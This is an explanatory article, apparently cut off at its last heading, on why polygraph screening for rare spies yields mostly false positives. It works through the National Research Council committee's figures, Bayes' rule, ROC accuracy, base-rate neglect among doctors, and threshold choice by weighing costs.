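# The base-rate problem in screening for rare betrayers

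## What a screening test for disloyalty measures

Governments screen the people who hold their secrets to find the few who might betray them. An agency tests everyone in a group, whether or not it has reason to suspect any of them, and then looks more closely at those who fail. The base-rate problem is that when spies or saboteurs are very rare, the loyal people who fail the test can outnumber the disloyal people it finds many times over.

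If an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, gives everyone a test that wrongly fails one loyal employee in twenty, about 500 of the 9,990 loyal employees will fail. Even if every spy fails too, the agency will have about 510 names and no way to tell from the test which 10 are spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his opening statement to a news conference, the statistician Stephen Fienberg (2002) used the same population of 10,000 to explain why the polygraph, or lie detector, is a poor tool for screening employees for spies. In his example, about 1,600 people would fail a test that caught eight of the ten spies.

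### Screening and investigation

American agencies have relied on the polygraph more than any other test to screen for disloyalty, and they also use it to solve crimes. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council study by the committee that Fienberg chaired, contrasts the questions an examiner can ask in each use. After a known incident, the examiner can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what would make the answer a lie. Other evidence has often already identified the suspects, so a fair share of them may be guilty.

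In screening there is no known offence, so the examiner has to ask something that would cover whatever anyone might have done, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest employee may not know the true answer. The National Research Council imagines one who reacts to the question because he remembers carrying a badly wrapped classified report outside a secured area for a minute, while a colleague might not react, though neither is a spy. Agencies try to narrow the wording. Guidance to examiners across the intelligence agencies, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks* (2015), tells them to explain that an unauthorized recipient is anyone without the right clearance or a need to know, journalists included. The employee still has to judge how small a slip to worry about.

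Screening job applicants raises a further difficulty, because the employer wants to know what they will do later but can ask only about what they have done, which may be a different kind of act, such as taking drugs.

Agencies currently use polygraphs for both investigation and screening. In August 2026 investigators tested roughly 50 officers and civilians on the US military's Joint Staff over press leaks about the Iran war, as a former CIA officer recounts in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. Although they tested many people, this was an investigation, because a leak had already happened. Screening is routine, and people in the intelligence agencies must take a test every few years to keep their clearances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

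### What the instrument records

A polygraph records the body's reactions. In the US Department of Energy's screening programme, as the National Research Council describes it, the examiner first went through every question with the employee. The examiner then fitted air-filled tubes around the chest and abdomen to record breathing, two plates on the fingers to record the skin's electrical activity, and a blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm. The employee answered yes or no to questions about espionage, sabotage, leaks and foreign contacts. Each run took four to seven minutes, and an examination might include several. The examiner then gave one of three opinions: "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion". A significant response led to more tests, interviews or an investigation.

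Examiners judge loyalty from those recordings by comparing reactions to the relevant questions, such as those about spying, with reactions to comparison questions. In one version of the technique, the comparison questions tend to tempt almost anybody to lie. An example is "Have you ever violated a minor traffic law?" The theory is that a truthful person worries more about the traffic law and a spy worries more about the spying, so a stronger reaction to the relevant question counts against the employee. Practitioners claim that lying arouses people and that arousal changes the pulse, breath and skin. The National Research Council notes that they do not claim the instrument measures deception directly. But fear of a false accusation also arouses people, and people differ a good deal in how their bodies show arousal. A high score is evidence of deception only so far as deception, rather than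 something else, tends to produce it.

Newer instruments also produce a score, and someone still has to find out how that score relates to the truth. The Defense Department's Polygraph+ project, for example, includes scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) puts the project's price at $31 million.

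### Why the Department of Energy asked for a study

In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which the Department of Energy runs. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, became a suspect, and President Clinton directed the department to rebuild its counterintelligence. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, describes the screening that followed. In March 1999 the department began its first polygraph screening, of about 800 people, and that autumn Congress told it to cover 13,000. Laboratory scientists, whose own work was at stake, attacked the method as unscientific.

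At the request of Congress, the department then asked the National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that advises the federal government on science, to study how well polygraph tests separate lying from truth-telling (Fienberg and Stern, 2005, *In Search of the Magic Lasso*). The committee was to review the research on the test's reliability and validity, above all in security screening. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The department also wanted an assessment of alternatives and suggestions for research. It paid for the work, but according to the National Research Council, none of the committee's members had done polygraph research before. They spent 19 months on the study, visited the polygraph programmes of several agencies and heard from both sides of the debate.

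The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. In 2006 the department stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, though it kept a random testing programme.

### Four possible outcomes

The committee borrowed its method of measuring accuracy from medicine and engineering, where people had long faced the same problem with other tests. A person is either disloyal or loyal and either fails or passes the test, which makes four groups. The National Research Council labels them with letters.

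| | Disloyal | Loyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | a (true positive) | b (false positive) | a + b |
| Passes the test | c (false negative) | d (true negative) | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n (everyone) |

The *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of the population that is disloyal, (a + c)/n. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, it is 0.1 percent.

The test's *sensitivity* is the share of disloyal people who fail it, a/(a + c). Its *false-positive rate* is the share of loyal people who fail it, b/(b + d). Some authors instead report *specificity*, the share of loyal people who pass, which is one minus the false-positive rate. In the agency described at the start, sensitivity was 100 percent and the false-positive rate was 5 percent.

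An agency with a list of people who failed needs to know how many of them are spies. *Positive predictive value*, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of those who fail who are disloyal, a/(a + b). In the example it is 10 out of about 510, or roughly 2 percent. The *false positive index* is the number of loyal people who fail for each disloyal person who fails, b/a, which is 50 in the example. The Council uses this index because it makes the tradeoff between catching spies and failing loyal people plain. Each measure can be calculated from the other, since positive predictive value equals 1/(1 + false positive index).

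Sensitivity is the share of disloyal people who fail the test. It is easy to confuse with positive predictive value, the share of people who fail who are disloyal. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so adding 10,000 loyal employees need not change either. Positive predictive value comes from a row, which includes both loyal and disloyal people, so it also depends on how many of each were tested. If spies are rare, nearly all of them can fail the test even though almost everyone who fails is loyal.

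The table is hard to fill in for a real programme because the agency sees only who failed and who passed, and it is harder still if nobody has decided what counts as disloyal. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's programme, 85 showed significant responses and were cleared after admitting to minor infractions. Officials told the committee that the programme was meant to find serious breaches. If only serious breaches count, and none of the 85 was hiding one, all of them are false positives and belong in cell b. But some of the programme's representatives counted them as successes because each had admitted to something, which moves all 85 into cell a.

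The second count looks perfect only if one ignores the people who passed. The committee heard many times that almost everyone with a clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. If so, nearly all of the other 1,915 were false negatives, and a test for "any infraction" found little more than 4 percent of the offenders. Nobody had interrogated a comparison group of people who passed, so the 85 admissions could not show that the test had picked out the right people. The committee found that no agency it looked at had stable agreement on what the test should detect. From here on, disloyalty means serious disloyalty, such as spying or sabotage.

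### The threshold and the accuracy index

A test gives a score, and someone chooses the *threshold*, the score above which a result counts as a fail. The Council gives the example of glaucoma, an eye disease. Patients with glaucoma tend to have higher eye pressure than healthy people, but the two ranges overlap. With the threshold at a pressure of 20, the test catches 90 percent of the patients and also flags 50 percent of the healthy people. A higher threshold would flag fewer healthy people but miss more patients. Polygraph examiners face the same choice when they score each reaction from –3 to +3 and add up the scores. Which totals count as a fail is a policy decision, though the committee found little awareness of this among the agencies.

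A single pair of figures for sensitivity and false-positive rate describes a test at only one threshold. To describe the test as a whole, one can plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This plot is called the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, a name that comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and sonar. The curve starts at zero on both axes, at the threshold where nobody fails the test, and ends at 100 percent on both, at the threshold where everybody fails.

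Between those ends, a better test has a curve that bows farther from the diagonal. The diagonal represents guessing. An agency that fails 80 percent of its staff by lottery will, on average, catch 80 percent of its spies and fail 80 percent of its loyal employees. A perfect test would reach the top left corner, where every spy fails and no loyal employee does.

The *accuracy index*, A, which machine-learning researchers call AUROC, is the area under this curve. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect test. A is the probability that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee.

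The index is also easier to interpret when the threshold is set so that the test is equally accurate on the loyal and the disloyal. On the Council's standard curves, a test with an A of 0.7 then correctly classifies 66 percent of each group. The figure is 72.5 percent for an A of 0.8 and 81.8 percent for an A of 0.9.

A depends neither on the base rate nor on anyone's choice of threshold, so it allows a fair comparison of tests that different people ran on different populations. The same independence limits its use to an agency. A measures how well a test distinguishes a known spy from a known loyalist, a comparison no screener gets to make. It also covers the whole curve, including thresholds that would fail half the workforce, which no employer would tolerate. Two tests with the same A can therefore perform quite differently at the strict end of the curve.

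### Why "percent correct" misleads

The share of people a test gets right, (a + d)/n, is close to useless as a summary when betrayers are rare. A rule that passes all 10,000 employees without testing anyone is right about the 9,990 loyal ones and wrong about the 10 spies, so it is 99.9 percent correct even though it catches none of them. The test in the opening example caught every spy but was right about 95 percent of people, so it scores lower on this measure than not testing at all.

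The percentage of correct results also depends on how many of the people tested are guilty, even if the test stays the same. The Council gives the example of a test with an A of 0.90, set at a strict threshold where it catches one deceiver in five. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the test is about 60 percent correct. Among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, it is over 99.5 percent correct, even though eight of the spies pass.

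Examiners can also raise the accuracy rate by declaring difficult charts inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine data sets from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of "no opinion" results ran from 0 to 50 percent. The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' largest professional body, has cited average accuracy rates of 80 to 98 percent in studies published since 1980. Nobody can work out from such a rate how many of 10,000 employees would fail, or how many of the ten spies would be among them, without knowing the mix of liars and truth-tellers in those studies, the threshold, and the number of charts that examiners set aside.

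## Why most people who fail the test are loyal

The chance that a person who fails the test is a spy depends on the base rate, the test's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem combines the three, and you can derive it by counting people.

### Bayes' rule from head counts

Suppose an agency tests n employees. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. The agency has pn disloyal employees, of whom spn fail, and (1 – p)n loyal employees, of whom f(1 – p)n fail. Those two groups make up everyone who fails, so the share of them who are disloyal is

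positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 – p))

The n cancels out, so the share of spies among those who fail doesn't depend on the size of the agency. In the agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, every spy failed and so did 5 percent of the loyal staff. The formula gives a share of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2 percent, which matches the head count.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the test, that agency has 1 spy for every 999 loyal employees, so the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999, or p/(1 – p). To get the odds for someone who has failed, divide the spies who fail by the loyal people who fail:

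odds after a fail = p/(1 – p) × s/f

The last term, s/f, is the *likelihood ratio* of a fail, which is how many times more likely a disloyal person is to fail than a loyal one. In the example it is 1/0.05, or 20. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. Doctors use the same form to interpret medical tests, and *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends it for judging how much a positive study should raise confidence in a hypothesis.

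A failed test is evidence of betrayal, and here it raised the odds twentyfold. But the odds started so low that the person is still almost certainly loyal.

Turning the odds upside down gives the false positive index:

false positive index = (f/s) × (1 – p)/p

The first factor, f/s, depends on the test and its threshold. The second is the number of loyal people per spy in the population, which is 999 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The test can only reduce that ratio among the people who fail.

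### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show policy makers their options, Fienberg's committee calculated what would happen at two thresholds if an agency gave 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test with an A of 0.90. The committee thought the polygraph was less accurate than that.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
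| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the loose threshold, 80 percent of the spies fail and so do 16 percent of the loyal employees. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.80/0.16, or 5, and the odds for someone who fails rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 200. Investigators would have to look into 1,606 people, only eight of whom would be spies. The other two spies would have passed.

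At the strict threshold, only 0.39 percent of the loyal employees fail. A fail is now much stronger evidence of spying, with a likelihood ratio of about 51, and the list of people who fail is short enough to investigate properly. But 39 of the 41 people on it are loyal, and eight of the ten spies pass the test and keep their access.

A pass also changes the odds, though not by much. Before the test, 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass, the figure is about 1 in 4,200 at the loose threshold and about 1 in 1,245 at the strict one. An agency that relaxed its other precautions for people who passed the strict test would be relying on almost no evidence. Which threshold is better, if either is worth using, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

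### The same test on criminal suspects

People who have seen the polygraph work in criminal cases may find these numbers hard to believe. Fienberg's committee therefore applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and compared the results with those for the 10,000 employees. It also added an intermediate threshold, at which half of the guilty fail.

| Share of guilty people or spies who fail | Suspects who fail | Guilty among them | Employees who fail | Spies among them |
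|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4,800 | 4,000 (83 percent) | 1,606 | 8 (0.5 percent) |
| 50 percent | 2,670 | 2,500 (94 percent) | 345 | 5 (1.4 percent) |
| 20 percent | 1,019 | 1,000 (98 percent) | 41 | 2 (4.9 percent) |

Suspects and employees take the same test, and at the loosest threshold a fail multiplies the odds of guilt by 5 for both. A suspect's odds start at 1 to 1 and become 5 to 1, while an employee's start at 1 to 999 and become 5 to 999.

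An examiner who had spent a career testing suspects like these, where at least five out of six people who fail are guilty, might well conclude that a fail means guilt. If the same examiner read charts the same way at a weapons laboratory, at least 19 out of 20 people who failed would be innocent. Fienberg's committee warned against assuming that if the polygraph works well enough in criminal investigations, its use for screening is justified.

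Passing is less reassuring in a criminal investigation than in screening. Of the suspects who pass, 19 percent are guilty at the loosest threshold and 45 percent at the strictest. Almost all employees who pass screening are loyal, but so are almost all employees who take the test.

The comparison makes screening look better than it is, because it assumes that the test is equally accurate in both settings. All 57 studies that the committee used to measure the polygraph's accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and only four imitated screening by adding general questions. The committee judged that accuracy in real screening is almost certainly lower, partly because the questions are vaguer. If so, the true figures for employees are worse than those in the table.

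Doctors deal with the same problem by choosing whom to test. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The disease is common among people with those symptoms, so a positive result is more likely to be right than it would be for a member of the general public. A police force that tests only its suspects benefits in the same way, but an agency that tests everyone does not.

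Welsh police used facial-recognition software to look for wanted people at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 of them, according to Scientific American. Of those matches, 2,297 were wrong and 173, or 7 percent, were correct. These figures don't include the wanted people the software missed, so they can't be used to calculate its sensitivity. But if it missed nobody, about one fan in 980 was wanted, which is close to the committee's base rate for spies, and the software wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of everyone else. That false-positive rate is less than a tenth of the one the committee assumed at its loose threshold, yet there were still 13 false alarms for each correct match.

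### How much each factor matters

The formula for the index has only two factors, so an agency can compare how much it could gain by improving the test, moving the threshold or testing a different group. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the committee's study, lists the index for four levels of accuracy and four base rates. These are the values when the threshold is set so that 80 percent of disloyal people fail.

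| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

A test with an A of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 741 loyal people fail it for each spy who does, compared with 999 if employees were picked by lottery. Raising A to 0.90 lowers the number to 208. Keeping A at 0.90 and making the threshold so strict that only 20 percent of spies fail lowers it to 20. If half the people tested were guilty, the test with an A of 0.90 and the original threshold would fail 0.21 loyal people for each guilty one, about a thousandth of the number at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

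From figures like these, Fienberg's committee concluded that the base rate is by far the most important of the three. That is true in the situations where people actually use polygraphs, because the base rate varies so much more than the other two. Between a group of suspects and the staff of a laboratory, (1 – p)/p changes by a factor of about 1,000, while f/s changes by a factor of about 37 across every accuracy and threshold in the appendix. In the formula itself, cutting f/s to a tenth of its value has the same effect on the index as cutting (1 – p)/p to a tenth.

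Improving accuracy also cuts the index by a larger proportion when an agency accepts that it will miss most of its spies. If 80 percent of spies must fail, raising A from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the index to between a third and a quarter of its value. If 20 percent is enough, the same improvement cuts it from 370 to 20.

The committee's figures differ slightly. In its worked example, 1,598 loyal people fail alongside 8 spies, so the index is about 200. The appendix gives an index of 208 for what should be the same test at the same threshold, and elsewhere the committee uses 208 to put the number of loyal people who fail at 1,664.

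The committee's statistical model explains most of the difference. This *equal-variance* model assumes that the scores of loyal people and spies follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for spies. The distance between the two averages determines A, and for an A of 0.90 it is 1.81 standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width). For 80 percent of the spies to fail, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below their average, which puts it 0.97 above the loyal average. About 16.6 percent of loyal people would also fail at that threshold.

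An index of 208 implies a false-positive rate of almost 16.7 percent, which matches the model apart from rounding, but the worked example uses 16.0 percent. There are similar small gaps at the other thresholds, where the worked figures give indexes of 68 and 19.5 and the appendix gives 70 and 20. These gaps don't matter in practice. The committee chose the model for its simplicity and warned readers to trust the orders of magnitude rather than the exact numbers.

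### How accurate the test would have to be

One can also run the calculation backwards and ask how good a test must be before a person who fails it is as likely to be a spy as not. Half of those who fail are spies when the false positive index is 1. Setting the index to 1 and solving for the false-positive rate gives

f = s × p/(1 – p)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees is a betrayer and the test catches 80 percent of betrayers. For betrayers to make up half of the people who fail, the false-positive rate f has to be 0.8/999, or about 0.08 percent. In the agency of 10,000, only 8 loyal employees could fail, compared with 1,598 under the committee's test.

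In the equal-variance model, the threshold would have to be 3.16 standard deviations above the loyal average for so few loyal people to fail. The threshold would still have to be 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average, so the two averages would have to be 4.0 standard deviations apart, more than twice the distance in the committee's example. That distance corresponds to an A of 0.998.

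The requirement is a little lower for an agency that can accept missing more spies. A has to be 0.990 if half of them may pass, and 0.972 if eight out of ten may pass. Both are still far above the 0.90 that the committee thought too generous.

Even 0.998 may be too low in practice, because the calculation relies on the far end of the bell curve, where the model is least trustworthy. If one loyal employee in 500 had an extreme reaction to being questioned about spying, for reasons unrelated to guilt, about 20 of the 9,990 loyal employees would fail however well the test worked on everyone else, and at most 10 spies could fail with them. Finding out whether a test met the requirement would also take a very large study, since a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent means one mistake in about 1,250 loyal people.

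The same standard appears in Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), which psychologists had been citing for decades before the committee met. Meehl and Rosen examined the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if people make more correct decisions with it than they would from the base rate alone, which they called the "antecedent probability". For most of the tests in the clinical literature, they found it difficult or impossible to tell whether they met this standard.

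An agency with very few spies would pass everyone if it decided from the base rate alone. Compared with passing everyone, using the test adds a correct decision for each spy who fails and removes one for each loyal employee who fails. The test therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of those who fail are spies. At the loose threshold, the committee's test adds 8 correct decisions and removes 1,598.

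The same test easily meets the standard among the criminal suspects. Passing every suspect or failing every suspect would be right 5,000 times out of 10,000, and the test is right 8,200 times.

The objection to using Meehl and Rosen's standard for spies is that it treats every mistake as equally bad. An agency may reasonably think that missing one spy is worse than investigating several innocent people, so a test that fails the standard might still be worth having. But the standard matters to an official judging someone who has failed, because that person is probably loyal unless the test meets it.

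### What the examiners' own figures imply

A polygraph examiner could answer that the committee underrated the test. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association surveyed the research and estimated the accuracy of screening tests at 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence range of 0.77 to 0.93, based on 14 studies and 1,194 scored examinations. Nelson (2015) reports these figures in *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*. He was the Association's president at the time, though he wrote in his own name.

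If 0.85 is both the share of spies who fail and the share of loyal people who pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive index is then about 176. The Association's figure is slightly better than the committee's loose threshold and leads to the same conclusion. At the top of the confidence range, 0.93, about 75 loyal people would still fail for each spy who did. At the average accuracy, half of those who failed would be disloyal only if 15 percent of the agency's employees were.

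The survey's more detailed figures make screening look a little worse. Among deceptive people, 77 percent failed, 11 percent passed, and the rest had inconclusive results. Among truthful people, 72 percent passed, 14 percent failed, and the rest had inconclusive results. The figure of 0.85 is higher than both 77 and 72 percent, so it evidently leaves out the inconclusive tests. With all the results included, about 182 loyal people fail for each spy who does. In an agency of 10,000, about 1,400 loyal employees would fail and another 1,400 would get no clear result, and the agency would have to decide what to do about both groups.

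The survey also reports a positive predictive value (the share of people failing the test who are lying) of 0.83 for screening tests. Nelson points out that this figure holds only when half of the people tested are deceptive. With the survey's own error rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about half of one percent of the people who fail would be lying.

His better argument is that the polygraph should be compared with the unaided judgment officials would otherwise rely on. Police officers judging without aids can tell lies from truth about 56 percent of the time. Nelson cites an analysis by Honts and Schweinle, which found that screening polygraphs improved significantly on unaided judgment, for people judged deceptive, at base rates from 2 to 83 percent. A later analysis he co-wrote extended the lower end to 1 percent. But even 1 percent is ten times the base rate in the committee's example.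 And an agency that does no screening is not asking officials to guess which of its 10,000 employees are lying, so beating their guesses does not show that screening is worthwhile.

The two sides disagree less about what to do with someone who fails. Nelson writes that a screening test alone should not be the basis for action that may affect a person's rights, liberty or health. Fienberg's committee said that if agencies screen at all, a fail should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not decide anything about the person's job. The odds form supports both positions, because a fail that multiplies the odds by five or six gives an investigator a reason to look at one file before another but is far from showing that the person is a spy.

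### Why people misread a failed test

The mathematics is simple, but experienced people regularly get it wrong. A common mistake is to treat a test's sensitivity as its positive predictive value, which ignores the base rate. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues do this in 1955 by assuming that the share of patients with a condition who showed a sign was the same as the share of people showing the sign who had the condition.

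The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on the same tendency, which Scientific American retells. Participants read about Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail, and were asked whether he was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most chose librarian, although the United States has more than 11 farmers for every librarian. The description would have to be more than 11 times as common among librarians as among farmers for librarian to be the better guess.

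Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. The best-known problem comes from the physician David Eddy, and *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of it. One percent of the women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 percent of the women with cancer and 9.6 percent of those without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer. When Eddy put a problem of this kind to doctors in 1982, most answered about 75 percent, which is close to the test's sensitivity.

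In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) reported an earlier, simpler question they had put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School teaching hospitals. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, how likely is it that a person who tests positive has the disease? The rates are the same as in the agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and the answer is again about 2 percent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95 percent.

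The question did not give the test's sensitivity, so the participants had to assume it was close to perfect. This omission cannot explain the answer of 95 percent, because a lower sensitivity would make the right answer even smaller. Manrai, Bhatia, Strymish and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, repeated the question with 61 doctors and students in Boston and got nearly the same result. Fourteen answered correctly, and 27 again said 95 percent.

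People solve base-rate problems better when they see counts of people instead of percentages. In the mammogram problem, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. Eight of those 10 have a positive mammogram, as do about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. These counts make it fairly easy to see that about 8 of every 103 women with a positive result have the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* with 60 students at the University of Salzburg, who worked through 15 such problems. The students reasoned correctly 16 percent of the time when the problems used percentages and 46 percent of the time when the same problems used head counts.

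*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a later paper on how doctors interpret tests, calls such counts *natural frequencies*, meaning counts that preserve the base rate. They help partly because they leave less arithmetic to do. The count of 95 women without cancer who test positive already reflects how many healthy women there are, so nobody has to multiply by the base rate.

Later research also finds an improvement, but a smaller one, and most people still get the answer wrong with head counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of such experiments in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*. On average, 4 percent of participants solved the problems when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24 percent did when they were given as head counts.

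*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected the base rate to varying degrees when they judged medical scenarios. In one example, a patient has a 5 percent chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan. The scan detects 85 percent of such fractures and is wrongly positive in 25 percent of patients without one. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is about 15 percent, so the bone is probably intact.

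These experiments tested doctors and students on written problems, and security officials with real polygraph results might do better or worse. But the way an agency reports a result could easily lead officials to make the same error. At the committee's loose threshold, an agency could accurately say that the test "catches 80 percent of spies and clears 84 percent of loyal staff" or that "1,606 people failed, and 8 of them are spies." An official who hears only the first description cannot work out the second without the base rate.

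Participants in the experiments were usually given the base rate. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* notes that when researchers found people using base rates, it was only because the experimenter had supplied them, and that even irrelevant base rates then swayed people. An official reading a polygraph report usually has no base rate, because nobody knows how many spies the agency has.

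## Where to set the threshold

An agency can move the threshold whenever it likes, but for any given test, moving it reduces one kind of mistake, missed spies or falsely flagged employees, and increases the other. The agency cannot choose how many spies it employs, and Fienberg's committee expected further work on the polygraph to improve its accuracy only modestly.

The committee calls a threshold *suspicious* if many people fail at it and *friendly* if few do. In its example of 10,000 employees, the loose threshold is suspicious and catches eight of the ten spies, while the strict one is friendly and catches two.

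### Why catching more spies means failing more loyal people

In the committee's equal-variance model, spies score higher on average than loyal employees, but the two groups' bell curves overlap. When A is 0.90, the averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart, so about 3.5 percent of loyal employees score higher than the average spy, and the same share of spies score lower than the average loyal employee.

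The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and everyone to the right of it fails. If the agency moves the line to the left, it catches more spies but also fails more loyal people, because some people in both groups get the same scores and the agency can't tell them apart by score alone. Only a better test, which pushes the curves farther apart, lets the agency catch more spies and fail fewer loyal people at the same time.

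As the threshold becomes more suspicious, the agency also fails more loyal employees for each additional spy it catches. In the committee's example, moving from the friendly threshold to the intermediate one catches three more spies and fails 301 more loyal employees, or about 100 per spy. Moving from there to the suspicious threshold catches another three and fails 1,258 more loyal employees, or about 420 per spy. The average over both moves is about 260 per spy.

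A cutoff stricter than the suspicious threshold falls where loyal employees' scores are most concentrated. To catch nine of the ten spies, the agency would have to fail about 30 percent of its loyal staff, and to catch 99 percent of spies, about 70 percent.

### Weighing a missed spy against a false suspicion

Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a spy than to suspect a loyal employee. Fienberg's committee gives the usual rule in an appendix on medical diagnosis, and one can derive it by considering a single score.

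Take all the employees who got the same score. Passing them does harm only if they are spies, and failing them does harm only if they are loyal. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, the agency should fail them if

share of them who are disloyal × cost of a miss > share of them who are loyal × cost of a false suspicion

By Bayes' rule, the odds that one of these people is a spy equal the odds before the test times the likelihood ratio of the score. Substituting that and rearranging gives the rule:

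likelihood ratio of the score > (loyal share × cost of a false suspicion) / (disloyal share × cost of a miss)

The shares on the right are now those of the whole workforce. (The appendix prints the two costs the other way round, which conflicts with its own definition of them.)

The likelihood ratio of a score is the height of the spies' curve at that score divided by the height of the loyal curve. In the equal-variance model, it equals e^(1.81x – 1.64) for a score x standard deviations above the loyal average. The ratio rises with the score, so the agency can follow the rule by failing everyone above a single threshold.

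At the suspicious threshold, a fail has a likelihood ratio of 5, but that figure covers everyone above the threshold, including people with very high scores. A score just above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12. The odds that someone with that score is a spy are about 1 to 890, barely higher than the 1 to 999 before the test. Failing people with that score makes sense only if missing a spy is at least 890 times as bad as suspecting a loyal employee.

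The same calculation gives a cost ratio for each threshold in the committee's example, with 1 spy per 1,000 employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Standard deviations above the loyal average | Likelihood ratio of a score at the threshold | Threshold is best if a miss is this many times as bad as a false suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80 percent | 0.97 | 1.12 | about 890 |
| Intermediate | 50 percent | 1.81 | 5.2 | about 190 |
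| Friendly | 20 percent | 2.65 | 24 | about 42 |

Suppose an agency decides that missing a spy is 260 times as bad as suspecting a loyal employee, and counts each false suspicion as one unit of harm. The suspicious threshold then results in 1,598 units of harm from false suspicions and 520 from the two missed spies, about 2,120 in all. The friendly threshold has almost the same total, because it flags 260 fewer loyal employees for each additional spy it misses. The best threshold lies between them. There, about 56 percent of spies and 5 percent of loyal employees would fail the test, for a total of about 1,630 units. With no test, the ten missed spies would result in 2,600 units.

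A threshold is better than not testing only if the cost ratio is higher than the false positive index at that threshold. The index is about 200 for the suspicious threshold and 20 for the friendly one. If a missed spy is only 100 times as bad as a false suspicion, the suspicious threshold therefore does more harm than not testing, even if testing is free.

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every mistake equally, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 before someone fails. This puts the threshold about 4.7 standard deviations above the average for loyal people. Fewer than one spy in 500 would fail, so the rule would pass almost everyone.

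The ratios also depend on the base rate. If only 1 employee in 10,000 were a spy, the agency would need a ratio of about 8,900 to justify the suspicious threshold and 420 to justify the friendly one. The figures of 890 and 42 are rough because they depend on the exact shape of the two curves at the threshold, while 260 depends only on the head counts. All three assume that every false suspicion does the same harm and that the harms add up. That may be wrong at the suspicious threshold, because 1,600 cases at once could overwhelm the investigators who have to clear them.

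### Whether to put numbers on the costs

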